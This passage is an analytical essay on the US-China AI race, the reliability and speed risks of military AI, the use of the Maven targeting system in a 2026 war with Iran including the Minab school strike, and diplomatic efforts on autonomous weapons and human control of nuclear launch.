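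Computing power became more important than most of these writers expected. Allison and Schmidt wrote in 2020 that "in AI, brain power matters more than computing power." Seven months later, Schmidt and Robert Work warned Congress that cutting-edge AI needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and data, and that a single plant 110 miles from China made most of the world's most advanced chips. NSCAI wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. But Work still listed data collection among China's advantages at a press briefing in April 2021 (Seapower, 2021).

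The dispute over how to win is now largely about chips. Babic and Wong (2026), who are critical of the race framing, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers export controls essential to slowing China down. That shows that people in the industry think chips are the bottleneck, but it doesn't measure how much each ingredient contributes.

Data may yet prove important. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Lee described the same loop, in which users generate data and the data improves the product, but here it would favour whoever has the most popular AI assistant, not the country with the most mobile payments.

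### How far behind China is

The available measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The real gap between the countries could be smaller, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, or larger, because American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

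The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in ability is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In another Epoch AI estimate, the average lag is three months.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, uses 17 tests and reports a larger gap. Open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers prepare their models for the public ones, in which case the larger figure is closer to the truth. But the post uses only about 110 results, and one commenter was still debating with its author which models to count as equal.

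The sources disagree about the trend as well. The LessWrong post finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis on a personal website, measures the gap as the time since a closed model reached the same score. It finds that the gap shrank from nearly ten months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by the middle of 2026. V3 and R1 were different models released a month apart, so both sources could be right about the winter of 2024–25, but not about when the gap was smallest.

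In 2026, estimates of how far behind the best downloadable models were generally ranged from two to ten months, with most in the lower half of that range. That gap is small enough to justify NSCAI's description of China as a serious competitor, but it is far from the overtaking that Schmidt had predicted.

DeepSeek's rise also bears on the fourth step, because the company was not one of the five national champions that Allison and Schmidt said President Xi had chosen. According to SemiAnalysis, its V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Close ties to the state were evidently not required to build a competitive model, though the champions were not a failure, since one of them, Alibaba, now makes some of China's strongest models.

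The open-weight releases are harder to reconcile with the second step, the claim that leads compound. If each advance made the next one easier mainly for the leading country, the gap should have widened every year, but on most of these measures it has stayed at a matter of months. One reason may be that followers can learn from the leader's published methods and products. That would explain why China stays close, but it wouldn't show that China could lead. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

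A lead of a few months in AI also matters less if an army takes years to put the technology to use. Scharre notes that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment. In his interview with Rodriguez, he describes the military contest as an "adoption competition", won by the organization that learns to use the technology. If he is right, the Pentagon could beat a rival that has a newer model but worse procedures for using it.

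### Whether events proved the race framing right

Supporters of the race framing can make a good case from the same facts. China became the main competitor, as they said it would, and it arguably met its target of leading the world in some areas of AI by 2025. They can also argue that a gap of a few months is too small to justify complacency. President Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it.

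They also have an answer to the failed forecasts. Schmidt and NSCAI had warned of what would happen if the United States did not change course, and it did, most visibly by restricting chip exports. Babic and Wong cite Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that the controls significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. On this view, China's failure to overtake the United States shows that the warning worked. That may be partly true, but establishing it would require an estimate of how far China would have got without the controls, and the original forecasts were too vague to help with that.

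Some supporters, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, go much further. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his essay against AI safety regulation, in which he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China gaining global dominance. Evidence that China lags only slightly does not establish his claim, because it shows that China is a capable rival but not that losing to China is more dangerous than building an AI that nobody can control.

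Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the race because it served their interests, and cites Andreessen's essay as one example. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so one of the framing's early critics is still arguing against it. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false, and the Chinese models are real.

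Critics have also continued to attack the idea that there is one contest to win. A collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge (2026) argues that the race story hides the political and economic conditions that shape AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the narrower point, which is harder to answer, that even a selfish country may not benefit from going fast. Companies and governments are hurrying, but that does not prove that hurrying is good for them.

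Supporters' best reply is that compounding has not properly begun. AI already writes much of the leading laboratories' code. If it also takes over most of the research, a laboratory four months ahead could use its better AI to improve that AI, and its lead could grow instead of staying roughly constant. The catch-up of 2025 and 2026 would then be a poor guide to what comes next. This is a serious possibility, and if it happened, the second step of the argument would hold.

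It would also make the race more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Racing looks most sensible under these assumptions, but a rival that shared them would have strong reason to stop the leader before it finished, by force if necessary. The leader would be under pressure to rush a system it might not be able to control. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether speed adds to the danger. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could help stability, because the uncertain period before anyone has such a system may be the riskiest. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, warns that competitors will cut corners.

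## Loss of control as a problem of fast and unreliable weapons

When strategists wrote about losing control of AI, they usually meant losing control of a battle or a crisis. They pictured machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene, or that fail in conditions nobody has tested. They wrote much less about systems that pursue the wrong objectives. The 2019 CNAS article that warned about the perception of a race assured readers that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising."

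### Flash war

In May 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked an audience in Washington to suppose that America's rivals "go to Terminators", weapons that decide for themselves, while American machines still only help people decide. He asked how the United States should respond if the Terminators make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

Paul Scharre quotes Work in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and treats the question as a security dilemma. Given the limits of AI in 2021, he thought people and machines together would make the best decisions, but machines alone would make the fastest. An army that keeps people involved might therefore lose to one that doesn't, so each side automates a little more to keep up. American writers called the result "hyperwar", and some Chinese scholars wrote of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for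 people to make decisions.

Armed forces already let machines take over one narrow task, defending ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles. Scharre worried that if they extended this to the rest of a war, a government's forces would act faster than its leaders could decide. A clash could spread before the leaders understood it, and both sides might struggle to end the fighting even if they wanted to.

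He draws a comparison with the stock market, where trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds. Their reactions to one another can contribute to a "flash crash", a sudden swing in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too quickly. Analysts call the military equivalent a flash war. No regulator can impose a circuit breaker on two countries, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

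The comparison with automated trading explains well how programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce a result nobody wanted. It is less useful as a forecast, because trading programs act within fractions of a second on a shared exchange, while armies have to move aircraft, ships and ammunition. A flash war is easier to imagine with cyberattacks or missiles than in a ground campaign. War is worse than the market in one respect, though, because a missile strike can't be cancelled afterward the way a mistaken trade can.

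The argument also assumes that a fast, bad decision is better than a slow, good one. That is plausible when a missile is seconds away, but much less obvious for a whole campaign, in which an army can quickly hit the wrong targets and be no closer to winning.

### Accidents

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, was more worried about accidents than about speed. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted the military's reasons for seeking technological superiority, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. He predicted that complex, opaque, new and interconnected technologies would produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, meaning behaviour that arises from interacting parts and that no designer planned. He concluded that the American security establishment would repeatedly "lose control of what it creates".

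Danzig's best point is that deterrence, the usual argument for superior weapons, works on people who are deciding whether to do harm but has no effect on software faults. Superior weapons may even add to the danger, because other countries soon copy new technology and may be less careful with it.

He therefore wanted the Pentagon to shift some of its effort from preparing for enemies to preparing for its own mistakes. Engineers should design systems from the start to fail less badly and recover more easily, because it is very hard to regain control of a technology once an army depends on it. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems, through shared reporting of accidents and joint contingency plans. This could help protect Americans too, since a pathogen or computer virus that escapes from a rival's laboratory can spread to other countries.

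The technical evidence for this worry came from JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon. The panel called AI "of great importance to DoD missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). But in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), it found deep neural networks immature in qualities such as reliability, maintainability and accountability. It was also unclear whether engineers could check these networks the way they check other software, and the panel called this a potential roadblock to using them in lethal systems.

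Engineers can check an ordinary program line by line against a written specification, but nobody can tell from a neural network's numbers what it will do with an unfamiliar picture. Models have become far more capable since 2017, but this difficulty remains. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues describe targeting software that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). They add that tuning a system for the place where an army tests it can make it worse elsewhere, even in places its training data covered.

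Scharre explains why a military might field an unreliable AI system anyway. The Pentagon has rushed weapons before. The V-22 Osprey completed only 33 of 103 planned tests, and the F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, which the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". Militaries are also used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly 32% of all deaths in the services. A military that accepts such losses as part of its work may also accept an unreliable AI system.

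Managers may not know they are taking a risk. Scharre notes that the accident rate of a new technology is unknown by definition, and that organizations under pressure can persuade themselves that the danger is small, as some researchers believe NASA did before the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986. This makes accidents harder to prevent than if commanders knew they were taking a risk.

### Nuclear weapons

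Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. AI could weaken that confidence if it became good enough at combining satellite pictures, radar and other signals to find hidden missile launchers and submarines. A government that feared losing all of these weapons at once would have reason to fire early in a crisis, or to let a machine order retaliation if its leaders were killed. It would have the same reason even if it overestimated its rival's AI.

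NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of the commission's 2021 report, mentions rivals' fear of an AI-enabled "bolt-from-the-blue strike" by the United States. The commission wanted Washington to declare that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also noted that some leaders may trust a machine to carry out a launch order more than they trust their own officers, a motive for automating launches that no such promise would remove.

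In a footnote, the commission says AI should help with nuclear early warning by detecting launches and comparing several sensors to weed out false alarms. That is sensible, since a false alarm is one of the most likely ways to start a nuclear war by mistake. But it also weakens the promise that a person will decide. A president with a few minutes to respond cannot check the warning independently, so the decision would rest largely on the software's output.

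People's behaviour in a crisis could make this worse. The introduction to the roundtable *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that new technologies affect decision-makers' psychology, which undermines the assumption that they will act rationally. Hype about a weapon can also influence their choices before any military has properly fielded it.

### Testing and human judgment

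The establishment's remedy had two parts. One was TEVV, the military's procedures for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does its job in the conditions where soldiers will use it. A drone's software could pass verification by recognizing every tank in an agreed set of pictures, then fail validation because it misses tanks that real crews have hidden under nets.

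The other part was human judgment. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. "Appropriate" could mean that a person approves each shot, or that a person approves an area and a type of target and lets the weapon do the rest. In CNAS (2021), Work proposed seven further principles for preserving human judgment and reducing the chance that a weapon escapes control or attacks something by mistake.

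NSCAI built its position on these foundations. Its chapter reaches four judgments:

1. Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are capable of ensuring that the United States fields safe and reliable weapons of this kind and uses them lawfully.
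3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

The argument depends heavily on the second judgment. The first is hard to dispute because it assumes that the weapons have been properly designed and tested, and the second assures readers that the United States can meet that condition. Without the second judgment, the third is also much weaker, since America's procedures could be better than China's and still not be good enough.

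NSCAI itself gave reasons to doubt it. As Scharre points out, the commission wrote in the same report that testing methods for older systems were insufficient and "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed." Two years earlier, in a study Congress had ordered, RAND found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where lives depended on them.

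The commission could reply that by "procedures" it meant the system of reviews and approvals, through which officials can refuse any weapon that hasn't passed its tests. Engineers would still have to invent better tests, but officials would know what to do with the results. This reading makes the report consistent but its judgment much weaker, because a review board cannot ensure that a weapon is reliable if nobody knows how to measure its reliability.

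Officials acted on some of this advice. In May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a new testing framework that would include monitoring deployed systems and measuring how confident an algorithm is in its answers.

### Objections to the remedy

Danzig had already rejected half of the remedy in 2018, writing that keeping "humans in the loop" was "of little and declining benefit". If machines act quickly and in ways that people can't follow, requiring a person to press a button adds delay but little understanding.

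Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that phrases such as "human-in-the-loop" don't describe how weapons behave. Some drones that loiter over a battlefield can switch between waiting for a person's approval and attacking without it. Some software doesn't fire weapons but strongly influences the people who do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra scrutiny for any military system that depends on modern AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person oversees it. This test would cover target-recommendation software, which a definition of autonomous weapons misses.

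Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the broadest criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that military AI policy is weakening safety engineering that the United States developed during the Cold War. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, held that society must first decide how much risk it will accept from a technology. Engineers then test whether a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that limit. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

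Modern engineers express such limits as safety integrity levels. The loosest of the four levels allows a protective system to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the strictest allows no more than 0.01%.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, nobody has set limits like these for military uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. AI companies instead offer general tests, such as puzzles and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a specific aircraft design for specific conditions, and would never approve a "generic" aircraft because it had done well on a range of tasks. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence, also took the general approach. A unit for rapid experimentation later replaced it. Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of an arms race with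 China for making this seem acceptable.

Their demand for a stated limit is hard to fault, because without one, "safe enough" means whatever the developer or the commander is comfortable with. But they go too far when they rule out human performance as a standard of comparison. AI does fail in different ways from people, as they argue, but in choosing targets the alternative to AI is usually a human analyst, who also makes mistakes, and a commander needs to know which makes fewer. Comparing averages would not be enough on its own, because one flawed program can repeat the same mistake across a whole war.

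Danzig now sounds less worried about haste. ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* quotes him saying that the Pentagon doesn't need a wake-up call about AI but does need "to get out of bed". This is compatible with his 2018 position, which accepted that the military had to keep up, but it shows how easily a warning about control can give way to a warning about falling behind.

### Maven in the Iran war

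The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that the Pentagon began in 2017. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it now does:

- It combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one map of the battlefield.
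- It produces lists of targets, by type, and ranks them by importance.
- It identifies the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggests a route and a weapon.
- After a strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

An officer can find a target and order the attack by clicking through a single program. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine programs.

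*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. By the White House's count, the US military hit more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's strikes averaged less than a minute and a half per target, though this doesn't show how long anyone had to review each one, because many officers shared the work and people had chosen some of the targets long before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small".

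Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, though accounts of what it did differ. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scanned and summarized documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. By May, the government had barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government later disclosed in a legal brief that the Pentagon was using Elon Musk's Grok in Maven against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

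The war is a useful test of the flash-war argument and has so far given it little support. Iran did not have faster machines that the United States had to match. American commanders wanted speed so that they could decide "faster than the enemy can react", as Admiral Brad Cooper put it in March. Speed has not brought victory either. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with success. But one war against a weaker opponent can't show what would happen between two countries that both had such systems.

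### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite pictures show that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016.

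Nearly all the press accounts agree that the Americans were working from old information. Just Security traces the error to an outdated entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency's records. The accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error.

In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which was probably "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, agreed. They said the base was probably on a list of targets that analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. People would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but it is unclear whether anybody did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake,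 since a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

Later reports made the human error look less innocent. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the systems involved were not connected and nobody saw it. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. By September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) was reporting that the Pentagon's investigators had found AI-assisted targeting to be a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence.

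These accounts can be reconciled. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site went onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. The software that assembled and ranked this list could have drawn on an old database entry that people had failed to correct. People would then have made the original mistake, and the software would have helped turn it into a strike before anyone caught it. This is an inference that only the full findings could confirm.

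Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That could be true in a narrow sense if the software worked as designed on bad data. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. His answer was candid, but it means the head of the company that built the model could not tell the public whether it had helped select a school.

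The Pentagon could settle much of this but hasn't. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

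### Did anyone foresee it?

The Tomahawk at Minab was not an autonomous weapon, because it flew to a target that people had approved. NSCAI's first judgment required authorization by a human commander or operator, and the strike apparently had it. Its second judgment was that existing procedures were capable of ensuring lawful use, but they can do so only if people follow them. If CNN's sources are right, officials in a hurry bypassed a procedure for catching this kind of mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

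A simple calculation shows why speed matters even when a person reviews every target. Suppose an army attacks *N* targets from a list on which a share *p* are really civilian sites, and its reviewers miss a share *q* of those. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

$$N \times p \times q$$

If 1% of an army's 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers miss one error in ten, the army should expect one mistaken strike. With 13,000 targets, it should expect 13, or 65 if hurried reviewers miss half of the errors. These percentages are invented, but software that speeds up targeting can do harm in both ways, by adding strikes and by leaving less time to check each one. It can also reduce mistaken strikes by making the list more accurate, which is Albergotti's point about the internet search.

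The accuracy of Maven's lists is not publicly known. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are old, and recognizing a truck in a picture is a different task from determining that a building has become a school.

The strategists foresaw parts of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reported that by April 2018 algorithms were already speeding up the identification of targets in Iraq and Syria. Danzig doubted that keeping a person in the loop would help. Scharre wanted armed forces to protect human control through training, doctrine and better-designed screens and controls. He also accurately described the pressure that speed creates. But writers on hyperwar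 expected that pressure to push people out of the decisions. In Iran, people remained involved in the decisions but had less time to think, and NSCAI had treated their presence as a safeguard in its judgments.

Officials accepted the target list but ignored the alerts to check it. "Over-reliance on AI", the phrase in many of the press reports, also doesn't quite describe what seems to have happened, because officials who simply trusted their software too much would have heeded the alerts as well. Accepting the list and ignoring the alerts both saved time. Something similar happened without any AI in 1988, when the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

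Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same mistakes faster. He told O'Connor that armed forces don't get AI tools with features that would help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

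## What diplomats tried to regulate

Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, but the missile strike on the school in Minab fell outside that subject because people had approved it. Autonomous weapons fit under an existing treaty for restricting particular kinds of weapon. Nuclear launch was a natural subject for talks between nuclear powers, and software that screens job applicants seemed to be a matter for economic regulators. No forum existed for a program that could hold a conversation about anything, and until 2023 hardly any diplomats asked for one.

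### Killer robots in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a short treaty with protocols attached, each covering one kind of weapon or its remains. In 1995, its members banned lasers designed to blind people, weapons that no army had yet used widely. Campaigners hoped for a similar early ban on autonomous weapons, which they said would be indiscriminate and leave nobody accountable.

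Experts met informally in May 2014, and in 2016 the member states created a formal group of governmental experts. The CCW had the right people and a suitable precedent, but it works by consensus, so any one of its members (now 128) can block a decision.

The early argument was about the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, had proposed in 2013 that every attack must remain under such control. This was clever, because diplomats could discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous machine. The United States preferred the wording of its own Pentagon directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any radar it finds in a certain valley over the next six hours. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the valley, the target and the time, but it is less clear whether anybody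 controls the attack in the fifth hour. American diplomats did not want that question settled by treaty.

American officials also argued that more accurate weapons could spare civilians and that the existing laws of war were enough. NSCAI agreed. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reported that the commission thought a ban would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons, while Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones".

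Russia also held that existing law was sufficient, and objected to new rules for weapons that nobody had defined. In 2018, China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. But it defined them as machines that nobody could stop once they had started and that would go on learning by themselves. A ban that narrow would have covered few weapons that an army would want.

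In 2019, the CCW's members endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review new weapons for legality and guard them against hacking and theft. Another principle is that diplomats should not describe the technology as if it were human. The principle added that year calls for "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Campaigners could read this as control and the Pentagon could read it as judgment, which is presumably why both sides accepted it.

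The campaigners' phrase has lasted anyway. Two days before the latest talks were due to end, the International Committee of the Red Cross's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) asked states to preserve "meaningful human control".

### Five days in November 2026

By then most governments supported the campaigners. In December 2023, 152 countries had voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, with four against. At the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count midway through the week.

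Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the text. He publishes through Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, so his tone is partisan, but his sequence of drafts is specific:

- **Early in the week:** A clear majority supports negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- **Thursday evening:** Every working part of the proposal is in square brackets, the sign of disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" has appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
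- **Friday afternoon:** The proposal is now for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seems able to explain.
- **Saturday, about 2:00:** States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions. Its legal force is left open.
- **Saturday, 3:30:** "Negotiate" has become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions have gone.

Løvold blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text, and Russia alone for the last cuts. China does not appear in his account.

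Reporters disagreed about what the conference had achieved. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describe the same document, and both headlines are defensible. States agreed for the first time to draft a text, which they will do over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the work to settle which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states should regulate. But Russia and the United States can each veto a binding result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

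NSCAI had expected Russia to sign a ban and then cheat. But in Geneva, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". A government that planned to ignore a treaty would have little reason to argue over wording until 3:30 in the morning, so Moscow may have thought a commitment would put it at some disadvantage.

The majority could now leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons that they did not join might still make such weapons disreputable, but it would not bind the armies with the most advanced ones.

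The talks may also have focused on the wrong systems. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, complained after the conference about "AI in the targeting cycle", a phrase that describes Maven, the software that recommended targets in the Iran war. Unless the drafters go beyond weapons that attack without further human action, they could produce a strong treaty that doesn't cover Maven.

### A promise about nuclear launch

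NSCAI was much more supportive of a promise that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The idea was already popular among arms-control experts. Klare describes a November 2020 meeting where a group of them urged the commission to insist on human control of all nuclear decisions. They also wanted automated "tripwires" in command systems to block any escalation that a person had not approved.

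NSCAI conceded that nobody could verify the promise but thought it would still help address "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Countries confident that their rivals were not building risky launch systems would have less reason to build their own.

The reasoning is good but the label is wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so learning that your rival will behave well gives you no reason to behave well yourself. NSCAI was describing what game theorists call a stag hunt or assurance game, in which each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

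| What happens | Value to you, assurance game | Value to you, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep people in charge | 4 | 4 |
| You automate and your rival does not | 3 | 5 |
| Both sides automate | 2 | 2 |
| Your rival automates and you do not | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be your estimate of the chance that your rival keeps people in charge. In the assurance game, keeping people in charge is worth 4*p* on average and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). You should keep people in charge when

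$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A promise that raises *p* from one half to three quarters would therefore change your decision. With the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, automating is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 4*p* for every *p*, so no promise can change your decision.

Nuclear launch is probably closer to the assurance game. A government that lets software start a nuclear war takes a terrible risk, and would do so mainly out of fear that an enemy might kill its leaders first. This makes NSCAI's position more consistent than it looks. The commission dismissed Russian and Chinese promises about autonomous weapons, which an army may want whatever its rivals do, but sought promises about letting software launch nuclear weapons, which few governments want to do anyway. NSCAI did admit that it was unclear whether Russia and China had the same worries.

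In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a problem with such promises. Even a government that secretly plans to automate gains if its rival doesn't (it gets 3 instead of 2), so it will make the same promise as an honest one. Hearing the promise therefore shouldn't raise *p* by much. The promise may still help at home, where officers and engineers can cite it against a proposal to automate.

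The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China followed on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, an official Chinese summary made the same point, so the evidence for it does not rest on the American account alone.

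Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to ruling it out.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", and people were involved at Minab. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the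 understanding would work.

Russia, the other country NSCAI wanted to recruit, was at least taking part in talks that week. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks. They had little else to build on, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

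### Civilian rules for civilian uses

Other officials worked on civilian AI in economic bodies. In May 2019, 42 governments adopted the nonbinding AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Under the principles, AI should benefit people, respect rights, be transparent and safe, and have somebody accountable for it. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a version that was also nonbinding.

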